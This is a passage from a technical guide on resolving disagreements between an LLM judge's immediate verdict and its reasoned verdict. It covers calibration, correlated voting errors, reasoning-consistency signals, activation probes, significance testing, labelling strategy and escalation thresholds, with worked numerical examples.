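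The correction doesn't transfer well to other subjects. When a curve fitted on answers to mathematics problems was applied to four other subjects, the same judge's expected calibration error (ECE) rose in all four. On instruction-following, it rose from 0.199 to 0.300.

A fitted curve can also fail within one subject if the items are harder than the labelled ones. FuturixAI's own decision model, with a curve fitted on mathematics answers of mixed difficulty, graded answers to problems that the answering model mostly failed. It gave them an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. It still separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89.

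This problem is worse on disputed items, because the disagreement itself selects them. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 snap verdicts a probability of 0.9 and 900 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. The reasoned verdict disagrees on 100 of these items, and the snap verdict is right on only 40 of those, although its probability is 0.9 on every one. A calibration curve fitted on all items can't correct this.

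| Figure | What it measures | Usual failure | Can rescaling repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snap probability | How the judge divides its probability between the verdicts when it has to answer at once | Overconfidence after chat tuning; sensitive to the prompt and to biases that flip even confident verdicts | Largely, if it already ranks right verdicts above wrong ones and the labelled items resemble those in use. The ranking itself stays the same |
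| Post-reasoning probability | How clearly one chain of reasoning has already announced the verdict | Almost always close to 1, for right and wrong verdicts alike | Hardly. Rescaling can lower the figure to the judge's average accuracy, but it can't separate right verdicts from wrong ones |
| Stated confidence | The number the judge writes when asked how sure it is | A few high, round values; overconfidence in its own answers | Partly. Rescaling can correct the average level, but it can't break ties. Digit probabilities can break them, with little gain in AUROC |

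## Further evidence that can break the tie

A confidence figure calibrated on all items can mislead on the disputed ones, so settling a dispute may take other evidence, some of which can come from the judge itself. A person can sample more chains of reasoning from any judge and count the verdicts. If the reasoning is visible, they can check whether its steps support its conclusion. With an open-weight judge, they can also train a probe on its activations.

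### Counting verdicts across several chains

Sampling works without token probabilities, and each chain takes as much compute as one reasoned judgment. If 100 of 1,000 items are disputed, sampling ten chains for each takes as much compute as the first reasoned pass over all 1,000.

In the worked pair, the chains split six to four, which is too even to show which answer the judge favours when it reasons. There is therefore hardly a reasoned verdict to compare with the snap score. If all ten chains had favoured B, the 95% interval for B's share would run from about 0.72 to 1, and the judge would clearly favour B when it reasons. B could still be the worse answer, especially if the chains tend to make the same mistakes.

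Suppose each chain is right 80% of the time and the two answers start out equally likely to be better. If the chains erred independently, each vote in an answer's lead would multiply the odds that it is better by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A 6–4 split, which is a two-vote lead, would then give odds of 16 to 1, or a 94% probability, and a 10–0 split would give odds of about a million to one.

Real chains share the same weights, the same prompt and the same two answers. A judge that mistakes length for thoroughness will probably do so in most of its chains. Yang and colleagues modelled this by giving each item its own probability q that a run of the judge is right:

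q ~ Beta(p × s, (1 − p) × s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here p is the judge's average accuracy and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two runs on the same item. As ρ approaches 0, q approaches p on every item and the votes become independent. As ρ approaches 1, q is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the judge is consistently right on some items and consistently wrong on the rest. On LLMBar, this model predicted the accuracy of majority votes with a median error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 points for a model that assumes independent votes. The measured correlations were at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 judges and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax judges.

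With p at 0.8 and ρ at 0.7, the same model gives these figures for ten chains:

| Split | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, errors correlated at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 6–4 | 94% | 53% |
| 8–2 | over 99.9% | 59% |
| 9–1 | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 10–0 | over 99.9% | 89% |

With correlated errors, a 6–4 split is almost no evidence. Even a 9–1 majority is less reliable than a single chain on an average item, because any dissent means the item is one of the hard ones. A unanimous vote raises accuracy only from 80% to 89%, and about three-quarters of all items would produce one. These figures cover all items and would presumably be lower on disputed ones, where the snap score favours the other answer.

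If a judge leans toward the wrong answer, more votes make that answer look more certain. A majority of nine independent runs is right 90% of the time when each run has a 0.7 probability of being right, but only 10% of the time when that probability is 0.3. Voting can still help on average. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had judges check whether research reports and coding sessions met stated requirements, and found that majority voting improved reliability, though with diminishing returns.

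Varying the wording between runs does not reliably correct a wrong leaning. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested two families of frontier models on financial questions, changing each question in ways that should not have affected the answer. Sixty per cent of the wrong answers had a consistency of 0.8 or more, and 77.7% of those were identical in every variant, which is nearly half of all the errors (0.60 × 0.777 = 47%). These models were answering questions, not judging answers, but a judge with a firm misconception should behave the same way.

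Rerunning one judge also doesn't show how it differs from other judges. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, one judge's scores for the same output over ten runs had an average standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the metric. Across three different judges, it was 0.100 to 0.221. For example, Mistral-Large-3 gave an average of 0.898 for faithfulness to the source, while GPT-4o Mini gave 0.823.

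Adding other judges to the vote helps, though less than their number suggests. If every pair of judges has the same error correlation ρ, then n judges carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier judges, including judges from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.2. By the same formula, ten runs of a MiniMax judge are worth about 1.4 independent votes, and ten runs of a Qwen3 judge barely more than one.

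If repeated reasoned verdicts on a disputed item split almost evenly, there is reason to stop treating the reasoned verdict as a serious alternative to the snap score. If the reasoned verdicts all agree, that shows the dispute with the snap score is real, and someone still has to settle it.

### Checking the reasoning against its own conclusion

A vote count uses only the last line of each chain. VERDI, a method that Qi and colleagues developed at the job site Indeed, uses the rest of the text. It applies to judges that check claims against a source, for example whether a generated description of a job applicant matches the applicant's résumé. In a single call, the judge lists the claims, looks for evidence for each, and gives a yes-or-no verdict. A program then computes three signals from what the judge wrote:

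- step-verdict alignment = steps that support the verdict / steps that reach any conclusion
- claim-level margin = claims on the larger side / all claims
- evidence grounding = share of the quoted text that really occurs in the source, with longer quotations counting for more

Suppose a judge checks five claims in a summary, reaching a conclusion on each in a separate step, and declares the summary accurate. It finds support in the article for three claims and none for the other two. The alignment and the margin are both 3/5, or 0.6. If the judge had declared the summary inaccurate after the same five steps, the alignment would be 0.4 and the margin would still be 0.6. If the judge presents 40 words as quotes from the article and only 30 of them appear there, the grounding is 0.75.

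A correct verdict can have low alignment. A summary with four true statements and one invented one is inaccurate, and a judge that correctly rejects it has an alignment of 0.2. The same problem appears in Qi and colleagues' worked example, where the judge verifies two claims, finds one fabricated and answers "no". They give the alignment as 0.67, but their own formula gives 0.33, since only one of the three steps supports "no". Anyone using the measure has to know whether a single failed step is meant to decide the verdict.

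VERDI feeds the three signals into a logistic regression along with four surface features: the length of the text and its numbers of hedging words, negations and quotations. The regression needs labelled items, at least 500 in each of the public tests, but no further calls to the judge. The table compares its AUROC with that of the token probability of the verdict on news summaries (SummEval) and general factual claims (FEVER):

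| Judge | Summaries, token probability | Summaries, VERDI | Claims, token probability | Claims, VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.371 | 0.717 | 0.523 | 0.737 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.373 | 0.681 | 0.494 | 0.699 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.417 | 0.654 | 0.421 | 0.648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.325 | 0.637 | 0.479 | 0.560 |

On a third set, made up of biomedical claims, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.511 with token probabilities and 0.910 with VERDI. More than 99% of GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities were above 0.999, so they were little help in ranking its verdicts. On summaries, Qwen's token probabilities were misleading, because its wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than its correct ones.

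VERDI also compares well with sampling. On 500 claims from FEVER, it scored 0.737, while a method that sampled five chains scored 0.582 and used five times the compute. On 500 summaries, the two scored nearly the same (0.667 for VERDI and 0.652 for sampling).

The implications of these results for snap scores are less clear. Qi and colleagues describe an analysis that ends in a verdict. If the judges worked in that order, VERDI outperformed the probability measured after reasoning, which is a weak baseline. But their sample prompt asks for "final_answer and analysis" in that order. If the judges wrote the answer first, the probabilities were closer to snap scores, and the analysis was an explanation added afterwards.

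On Indeed's own data, the result depended on the criterion. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, VERDI did best where each claim could be compared with a document. For the accuracy of job details, it scored 0.915, against 0.706 for token probabilities. It lost on two criteria. The first was whether the text made any claims about the applicant at all, where token probabilities scored 0.912 and VERDI 0.806. The judge was right on 98.7% of those roughly 476 items, so both scores depend on about six errors. The second was whether the text promised too much, where VERDI scored 0.459, below chance, and stated confidence scored 0.735. A judge looking for exaggeration has no list of claims to tally, so its written reasoning contains little that VERDI can use.

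Alignment, the signal that motivates VERDI, also contributed less than one might expect. On the in-house data for GPT-4.1-mini, alignment alone scored 0.698, the four surface features alone scored 0.843, and all seven together scored 0.832. Much of the method's success there came from how the judge writes when it is wrong, such as how much it writes and how often it hedges. Those patterns didn't carry over to other datasets, so a regression fitted on one kind of material needs refitting for another.

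As with critiques and scores, a mismatch is more informative than a match, because a coherent chain can still be wrong. On FEVER, 59% of the judge's errors had an alignment of 0.8 or more. Typically, the judge had misread the evidence at the start and reasoned consistently from there.

Qi and colleagues exclude pairwise comparison from VERDI's scope, but a person can do something similar by hand on a disputed pair. If a chain makes three points for A and two for B, and then picks B, the person can check whether the two points for B outweigh the other three, as they might if one of them is a fatal error in A. If they don't, the chain is poor support for B, and the snap score's preference for A becomes more credible. The person can also search the answers for each passage the chain quotes, which takes seconds and needs no judgment about quality.

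### Reading the judge's activations

Both methods so far depend on what the judge writes. A probe uses the judge's activations, which may carry information that never reaches the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested this on 50 open-weight judges with the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better. They read each verdict from the logits at the verdict position and averaged over both answer orders, so it resembles a snap score. These verdicts agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, compared with 84.6% for a probe trained on the same judges' activations.

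Some of that gain comes from surface features such as length. Always picking the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time on this benchmark, and a probe can learn that rule from the labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of nine surface features, including length and formatting, before training the probe. It still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. About half of its advantage over the shuffled control remained.

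The gain also depends heavily on the benchmark. The second column below gives the accuracy of a classifier that knows only how long the answers are:

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, both orders averaged | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy items | 77% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
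| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

The probe helps a great deal on benchmarks where answer length predicts the label. On the others the gain is small, and on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF it disappears or turns negative. The probe also had no consistent advantage over the judge's own score on two sets of grades in Indian languages, where each answer was graded alone, so length and order could not favor one answer over another. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest using a probe when length alone reaches about 75% accuracy, but they took this threshold from these eight benchmarks and advise others to recheck it. On RewardBench 2, picking the shorter answer beats the probe, but that rule would fail if longer answers stopped being the worse ones.

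It is tempting to conclude that the judges knew the right answer and failed to say it. Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims that this conclusion runs together:

- The human preference can be decoded from the activations. The probe shows this.
- Changing the activations changes the verdict. Their experiments on 41 of the judges show this too. Replacing activations a little past the middle of the network was typically enough to flip the verdict.
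- The judge used the decoded information to reach its verdict. They have no evidence for this and don't claim it.

In one experiment, researchers found a direction in the activations that carried the judge's preference for longer answers and removed it. The length bias disappeared, but agreement with the human labels didn't improve. A probe could still find the information that would have corrected the verdict, but the judge made no better use of it than before.

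One probe for a judge with 24 billion parameters had only 41 parameters, a weight for each layer and a constant. Such probes, given 256 labelled items per benchmark, were right 68.2% of the time on average across six judges and four benchmarks. The printed verdict was right 56.8% of the time, the majority verdict of five samples 58.1%, and the verdict from a prompt that warned against length and position bias 61.7%. Again, the advantage came from the benchmarks where length predicts the label. A probe moved from LLMBar to RewardBench 2 without new labels did 29 points worse, so the labelled items have to resemble the disputed ones.

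#### Probes that estimate whether a verdict is right

A probe can also predict whether the judge's verdict is correct, and this prediction can replace the judge's stated confidence. *Calibrating LLM Judges* trained such probes on about 23,000 labelled pairs, using activations from the last token after the judge had reasoned, and tested them on unseen benchmarks. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge on JudgeBench, the probe had an expected calibration error of 0.059 using one reasoning chain, compared with 0.107 for stated confidence and 0.276 for the vote share across ten chains.

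On the easier RewardBench, the ranking reversed. The same judge's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.027. The probe's ECE was 0.106 because its confidence estimates were too low for a judge that was nearly always right.

The probe improves discrimination much less than it improves calibration. On JudgeBench, its AUROC was 0.712 for the Qwen judge, compared with 0.692 for the judge's stated confidence. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, the probe scored 0.581 and stated confidence 0.580. For the smallest Llama judge, the probe scored 0.524, little better than chance. Only the probe was trained on labels, so ordinary rescaling of the stated confidence on the same labels might have closed much of the calibration gap. For finding wrong verdicts among disputed items, these probes are little better than asking the judge how confident it is.

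*Auditing the Judge* compares a probe directly with a snap score. Three open models solved mathematics problems and then judged their own solutions. The probe reading and the snap score, which was the probability of "yes", were both taken just before the verdict. The test was how many wrong answers each would catch if a person could review only the 5% of answers it scored lowest. The probe caught more in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points of all errors. The gap was largest for Gemma 3 12B on school mathematics, where the 5% came to about 66 answers. The probe's selection contained 39 of the 80 wrong answers, and the snap score's contained 21.

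To gain that advantage, the probe needed thousands of labelled answers from the same model and task, while the snap score needed none. When the researchers trained the probe on one mathematics dataset and used it on the other, it ranked answers worse than the untrained snap score in five of six cases. A probe trained on a different dataset is therefore a poor reason to overrule a snap score. The researchers also changed the numerical precision and the length limit between the datasets, so the subject matter may not be the only cause of the probe's worse results.

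A probe trained on correctness may have learned to detect the judge's belief that an answer is wrong, rather than actual errors. Training can't distinguish the two because the judge's belief usually matches the truth. The two kinds of probe would give different results only when the judge is confidently wrong, which is when a second opinion would be most valuable. *Auditing the Judge* did not test such cases.

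#### Predicting position flips

*Will the Judge Flip?* trained probes to predict, from a single presentation of a pair, whether the judge's verdict would change if the answers swapped places. The probes need no human labels because running the judge on both orders shows whether its verdict changes. On 534 pairs from JudgeBench, the probes had AUROCs from 0.621 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.850 for Qwen3-8B. They beat a combination of stated confidence, verdict logits, answer length and the judge's choice by 0.06 to 0.11 in AUROC. Without retraining, they reached 0.685 to 0.853 on MT-Bench.

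A flip probe saves nothing when only a few items are disputed, because judging each pair again in the other order shows directly whether the verdict depends on position. On a large dataset where a second pass is too expensive, the probe could help by identifying the verdicts most likely to depend on position, but it can't show which answer is better.

All of these probes require access to the network's internals, so they can't be used on Claude, Gemini or the commercial GPT models. Probing an open-weight model is no substitute, because it measures that model's activations rather than those of the judge whose verdicts are in dispute.

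### When both readings are wrong

If there are only two possible verdicts and one answer really is better, one of the two readings must be right when they disagree. But if the correct verdict is a tie, or the judge is giving scores and the right score is a third number, both readings can be wrong. When both are wrong, more votes for either one only add support for a wrong verdict.

The larger danger is that a judge's snap score and reasoned verdict are both wrong but agree, so nobody checks the item. On adversarial LLMBar, the judges' immediate verdicts were wrong more than half of the time, and this kind of agreement occurs if a judge's reasoning favors the same polished answer. Judges with different weights can also be wrong together. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such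 item. Half of the wrong verdicts on those items were "contradiction", although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of the dataset.

Neither extra reasoning chains nor an alignment score would reliably expose such an error, because the chains tend to repeat it and the reasoning can still be coherent. A probe might, because it learns from human labels and can contradict both the snap score and the reasoned verdict. Probes did this on LLMBar, but on JudgeBench, where response length doesn't indicate which answer is better, the average probe did little better than chance.

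## Deciding disputed items with a small labelled set

Human labels can show, as the judge's own output can't, whether the snap score or the reasoned verdict is right more often on disputed items, and how often both are wrong. A few hundred labels are often enough. The procedure is to get both readings for every item, then label a sample of the disputed items and some of the agreed ones. After comparing the readings by type of task, the evaluator chooses a rule, tests it on held-out items and reports the result.

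Suppose a team uses a judge to mark 1,000 answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Half are solutions to mathematics problems and half are chat replies. The team has already ruled out the false disagreements described earlier, and people have labelled every answer. The snap score and the reasoned verdict agree on 850 answers and are right on 765 of them. On the other 150, the reasoned verdict is right on 90 and the snap score on 60. Overall, the reasoned verdict is right on 855 answers (85.5%) and the snap score on 825 (82.5%).

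### Choosing what to label

Labels on the 850 agreed items don't help compare the snap score with the reasoned verdict, since they only measure how often both are wrong. The team could have saved 750 labels by labelling just the 150 disputed items and a random 100 of the agreed ones. If the judge were right on 90 of those 100, the 95% interval for its accuracy on agreed items would run from about 83% to 94%, which is precise enough for most purposes.

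The reasoned verdict would be right on 180 of the 250 labelled items, or 72%, but this far understates its overall accuracy because disputed items are overrepresented in the sample. Weighting the accuracy on agreed and disputed items by each group's true share corrects this and gives 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.60, or 85.5%.

The number of disputed items a team needs to label depends on how much more often one reading is right than the other. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about 20 disputed items if one reading is right on 80% of them, 47 if it is right on 70%, and 194 if it is right on 60%.

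The labellers should see neither verdict and none of the judge's reasoning, since a fluent argument for one side could sway them. The labelled items should also match the decision the judge will make. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Its scores correlated respectably (0.47) with the reference labels, but when it picked the best of the four answers, it captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random pick. Much of the correlation came from some prompts drawing better answers than others, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. A team that uses its judge to pick winners should therefore label sets of competing answers to the same prompt.

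### Testing whether the difference is chance

McNemar's test compares two readings of the same items using only the disputed ones. If the readings were equally good, each dispute would be a coin toss. With b disputes won by one reading and c by the other, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

In the example, the test statistic is 30² / 150 = 6.0, with a p-value of about 0.014. An exact binomial test gives 0.018 and is safer when there are few disputes. Yang and colleagues used the exact test to compare judges, including only items on which both judges gave a readable verdict.

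The reasoned verdict is probably more accurate overall, but it was right on 60% of disputed items (95% interval 52% to 67%), so it is still a weak guide to any single one.

The test has to count each item once. If the team ran ten chains of reasoning per item and treated each as a separate observation, the same 60–40 split would become 900 votes against 600, and the statistic would rise from 6 to 60 with no new items. Hossain and colleagues measured this effect with ten judges voting on which of two systems is better. In repeated samples of 100 answer pairs, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

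### Splitting the disputes by task

| Task | Disputed items | Reasoned verdict right | Snap score right | McNemar's statistic | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 48 | 12 | 21.6 | 0.000003 |
| Chat | 90 | 42 | 48 | 0.4 | 0.53 |

The reasoned verdict's whole advantage comes from mathematics. The snap score is slightly ahead in chat. A rule that uses the reasoned verdict for mathematics and the snap score for chat would get 861 items right (765 + 48 + 48), or 86.1%.

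The snap score won 48 of the 90 disputes in chat, six more than the reasoned verdict, but this is weak evidence for the rule. If the two were equally good in chat, whichever came out ahead would still win about 49 on average by chance.

Finer splits make this problem worse. With ten task types and no real differences, there is a 40% chance that at least one type will show a p-value below 0.05. Holm's correction guards against this by testing the smallest p-value against 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest against 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. When Yang and colleagues applied it to 18 comparisons between successive versions of a judge, only two remained significant. In the example, the mathematics result easily meets the corrected threshold. It is best to choose the task types before looking at the labels, and to base them on differences that earlier evidence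 supports, such as whether the judge has a reference answer.

The team can check how stable its rule is by repeatedly choosing it on a random half of the disputed items and testing it on the other half. In mathematics, practically every split would favour the reasoned verdict. In chat, the team would usually choose the snap score, but in about one split in four the reasoned verdict would be ahead in the first half and the team would choose that instead. The team could sensibly follow the reasoned verdict in mathematics and use the snap score in chat, where it takes less compute and appears to be no worse.

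### What each rule gains

Here is how the simplest rules compare on the 1,000 items, assuming the stronger judge is right on 80% of the disputes and the human reviewer is right on all of them.

| Rule for disputed items | Items right | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Always the snap score | 825 | None |
| Always the reasoned verdict | 855 | None |
| Reasoned verdict in mathematics, snap score in chat | 861 | None |
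| Stronger judge decides | 885 | 150 judgments |
| Reasoned verdict in mathematics, a person decides in chat | 903 | 90 reviews |
| A person decides | 915 | 150 reviews |

Human review helps most where the readings are least informative. Reviewers correct the reasoned verdict in 48 of the 90 chat disputes (53%) and 12 of the 60 mathematics disputes (20%).

Even if reviewers decided every disputed item correctly, accuracy would reach only 91.5%, because both readings give the same wrong verdict on 85 items. Finding those errors by reviewing agreed items at random would take ten reviews per error, although the signals from the previous section, such as a judge's alignment score or a probe, might narrow the search.

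A stronger judge also needs to be tested on the disputed items. Its overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on these items, because they are harder than average and it may make the same mistakes as the first judge.

### Combining the two readings

All the rules so far ignore how strongly each reading favours its verdict. A logistic regression can use that. For disputed items, one version is

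log-odds that the reasoned verdict is right = a + b × V − c × S + d × M

V is log[(chains for the reasoned verdict + 1) / (chains against it + 1)]. S is the log-odds the snap score gives its own verdict, and M is 1 for mathematics and 0 for chat. The labelled disputes determine the four coefficients.

Suppose a = −0.1, b = 0.6, c = 0.5 and d = 1.4. For an item with a snap probability of 0.62 and a 6–4 vote for the opposite verdict, S is 0.49 and V is 0.34. The reasoned verdict then has a 46% chance of being right in chat and 78% in mathematics. If all ten chains had opposed the snap score, its chance in chat would be 75%.

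The regression gives a probability for each item, which helps in deciding which items to send to a person. A common rule of thumb calls for at least ten cases of the rarer outcome per coefficient. The snap score was right in only 60 of the 150 disputes, so by that rule the model can have at most six coefficients. It is worth using only if it also beats the simple per-task rule on held-out items.

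#### Why the log-odds don't simply add up

Adding the log-odds of the two readings is not a sound substitute for labels. Bayes' rule allows this when the readings are independent given the true answer, but two readings from the same judge are not independent in this way.

In the example, adding the two readings' log-odds overstates how reliable they are when they agree. An accuracy of 85.5% corresponds to log-odds of 1.77, and 82.5% to 1.55. The sum is 3.32, or a 96.5% chance of being right, but the readings are right on only 90% of the items where they agree. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 25 of the 1,000 items instead of 85. Their errors have a correlation of 0.45, so by the effective-vote formula given earlier, the two readings are worth about 1.4 independent ones. The regression avoids this error because it uses the labels to estimate how much weight to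 give each reading once the other is known.

Different judges can make the same mistakes, so using several doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were each right on 91% to 93% of a set of answer pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation between the errors of a frontier judge and a small open-weight one was only 0.07.

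A panel of less correlated judges is not always more accurate, though. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, while the majority of the three frontier judges alone was right on 93.3%. Hossain and colleagues also trained a program to use a small labelled sample to choose among four voting rules. Given 100 labelled examples from each of eight new sets of factual claims, it chose a plain majority every time. Elaborate weighting schemes may therefore seldom be worth their complexity.

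### Routing before the judge reasons

A team with thousands of future items may not want to get both a snap score and a reasoned verdict for each one. A router decides which items need reasoning before the judge gives any verdict. The simplest router is the task rule, which uses reasoning only for mathematics. If reasoning takes ten times as much compute as a snap score, then a set of 500 mathematics items and 500 others takes 500 × 10 + 500 × 1 = 5,500 units under this rule, compared with 10,000 for reasoning about everything.

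Zhang and colleagues built a more refined router, called RACER. An embedding model turns the question and the two answers into lists of numbers, and a small neural network uses these to set the probability of switching reasoning on. Training maximises the share of correct verdicts while keeping average token use below a limit. In effect, the method applies a penalty for extra tokens and switches reasoning on for an item when the expected gain in accuracy exceeds that penalty. The penalty rises until average token use falls within the limit.

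RACER also guards against future items that differ from the training data. It assumes the mix of items may shift by up to a fixed amount and trains for the worst mix within that limit, which means giving more weight to items where the router's choices lead to wrong verdicts. For their benchmark tests, Zhang and colleagues used a setting that counted a wrong verdict about 2.7 times as much as a right one. The method can reweight costs in the same way to guard against overspending, but they turned that off in those tests.

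On test items similar to its training data, RACER matched and often beat reasoning on every item, with about half the compute. On three other benchmarks, with an average compute budget four times that of judging without reasoning, it was 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate than the best competing router. Prompting the judge to decide whether it needed to reason didn't work, because it answered yes for nearly every item.

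There are several reasons to be cautious about using the router. It learned from 40,000 labelled pairs, so a team with a few hundred labels is better off with a rule for each task. Its lower-compute mode was also not a true snap score. Zhang and colleagues prove that training converges on a single best policy, but their proof assumes that the set of possible policies is convex, which isn't true of neural networks without further conditions. The proof covers only the training procedure and doesn't guarantee that the resulting verdicts are right. A router also saves no compute for someone who already has both readings.

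### Escalation with a guarantee

Another approach is to accept the judge's verdict only when it is confident enough and to pass everything else on. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to choose the confidence threshold so that the accepted verdicts come with a guarantee. The user sets two numbers: α, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, and δ, the acceptable risk that the guarantee fails. Then:

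1. People label a calibration set. Jung and colleagues used 500 items in most of their tests.
2. Starting with a very strict threshold, the procedure counts how many labelled items the judge would accept and how many of those verdicts would be wrong.
3. It computes an upper bound on the true error rate, which is the highest rate at which so few errors would still occur with probability δ or more.
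4. It relaxes the threshold step by step and stops at the last one for which the bound stays at or below α.

With α and δ both at 0.1, a threshold that accepts 22 labelled items passes only if every verdict is right. One that accepts 400 can have up to 31 errors (7.75%) and still pass. This limit is below 10% to allow for chance in the calibration sample.

In the 1,000-item example, the simplest such rule would accept the verdict only when the two readings agree. That gives 85 errors in 850 items, exactly 10%, but the upper bound on the error rate is about 11.5%. The team could therefore guarantee an error rate of at most 12%, but not 10%, and would have to leave all 150 disputes undecided.

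The same method works for a cascade of judges. Each judge handles only the items that earlier ones left undecided, its threshold comes from the labelled items that reached it, and the risk δ is divided equally among the judges. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 met its target of 85% agreement with people in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, while giving a verdict on 63% of items. GPT-4 alone, judging every item, agreed with people about 78% of the time. These models are long out of date, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the judge, because a bad judge gives verdicts on fewer items.

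The guarantee also assumes that the calibration items come from the same source as future ones and that the error rate generally rises as the threshold is relaxed. Jung and colleagues tested the first assumption by calibrating on answers from some chat models and judging answers from others, and the targets still held in more than 90% of splits. The guarantee covers the accepted verdicts as a group. If the team accepted the reasoned verdict on all 1,000 items, the error rate would be 14.5% overall but 40% on the disputed ones. To get a guarantee for disputed items, the team would have to calibrate on disputed items alone.

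A human reviewer can also get a disputed item wrong. On items that Jung and colleagues' cascade left unjudged, an average of 81.5% of annotators agreed with the majority, compared with 90.2% on the items it judged. If a single reviewer were right on 81.5% of the 150 disputes, the team's overall accuracy would be 88.7% instead of 91.5%.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) offers a less strict version that uses snap probabilities averaged over both answer orders. A threshold passes if the number of errors is at most α times the number of accepted items, minus one. With α at 0.1 and 400 accepted items, that allows 39 errors instead of 31. The guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a threshold with an error rate above α.

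A judge that is unsure of an item can also mark it a second time with more to go on. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had a judge mark factual answers from memory, try again with web search results if it was unsure, and pass the item to a person if it was still unsure. With a tolerated error rate of 20%, Qwen3-8B accepted 7% of items in one dataset from memory alone and 82% when the search step was added. Nobody seems to have tested going from a snap score to a reasoned verdict in this way, but the mathematics would be the same.

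The bound holds for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. Trying many pairs and keeping the one that accepts the most items makes it more likely that the chosen pair only looks reliable by chance. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of pairs. Even a coarse grid of five values for each threshold has 25 pairs, which reduces a δ of 0.05 to 0.002. Choosing the thresholds on one half of the labelled items and computing the bound on the other half avoids the problem.

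### When one kind of error costs more

So far every error has counted the same. Suppose that accepting an unacceptable answer costs the team five times as much as rejecting an acceptable one. The disputes fall into two groups:

- On 100 items the reasoned verdict accepts the answer and the snap score rejects it. Of these answers, 65 are acceptable.
- On 50 items the reasoned verdict rejects the answer and the snap score accepts it. Of these, 25 are acceptable.

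Always following the reasoned verdict means accepting 35 bad answers and rejecting 25 good ones, for a weighted error of 35 × 5 + 25 = 200. Following the snap score means accepting 25 bad answers and rejecting 65 good ones, for a weighted error of 190. The snap score now does slightly better, even though it is less accurate. Rejecting every disputed answer does much better than either, with a weighted error of 90, because its only mistakes are the 90 good answers it rejects.

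In general, accepting an answer pays only if the probability that it is acceptable exceeds

cost of a wrong acceptance / (cost of a wrong acceptance + cost of a wrong rejection)

Here the threshold is 5/6, or 83%, and both groups are well below it. Human review is worthwhile when it costs less than the expected loss from the best automatic decision. That decision here is to reject every disputed answer, which gives an expected loss per item of 0.65 in the first group and 0.50 in the second, where one wrong rejection counts as 1.

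### With no labels at all

Without labels, a team can still count the disputes. The two error rates must add up to at least the share of disputed items, here 15%, so at least one reading has an error rate of 7.5% or more. The team can't tell from the count which reading that is, or how many errors the two share.

The published comparisons support a provisional rule of trusting the reasoned verdict on mathematics and code when the judge has no reference answer. On chat, they give no strong reason to favour either the snap score or the reasoned verdict, so it is more honest to record disputed items as undecided.

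If only a total matters, the team can calculate it once from the snap scores and once from the reasoned verdicts, and see whether the conclusion changes. This check is useful, but the true total may not lie between the two results. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 answers are acceptable, and in 65 of the 85 shared errors the judge accepts a bad answer under both methods. The snap score then accepts 60.5% of all answers and the reasoned verdict 65.5%, both above the true 60%.

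Twenty labels are far better than none. If one reading is right on 15 of 20 randomly chosen disputes, the p-value is already 0.04.

### What to report

Readers of an evaluation need enough detail to see whether the rule for disputes could have changed the result. A useful report includes:

- the judge's exact version, both prompts, the sampling settings, and the number of chains and answer orders
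- the number of agreed, disputed, tied and unreadable items, and how the software treated the last two
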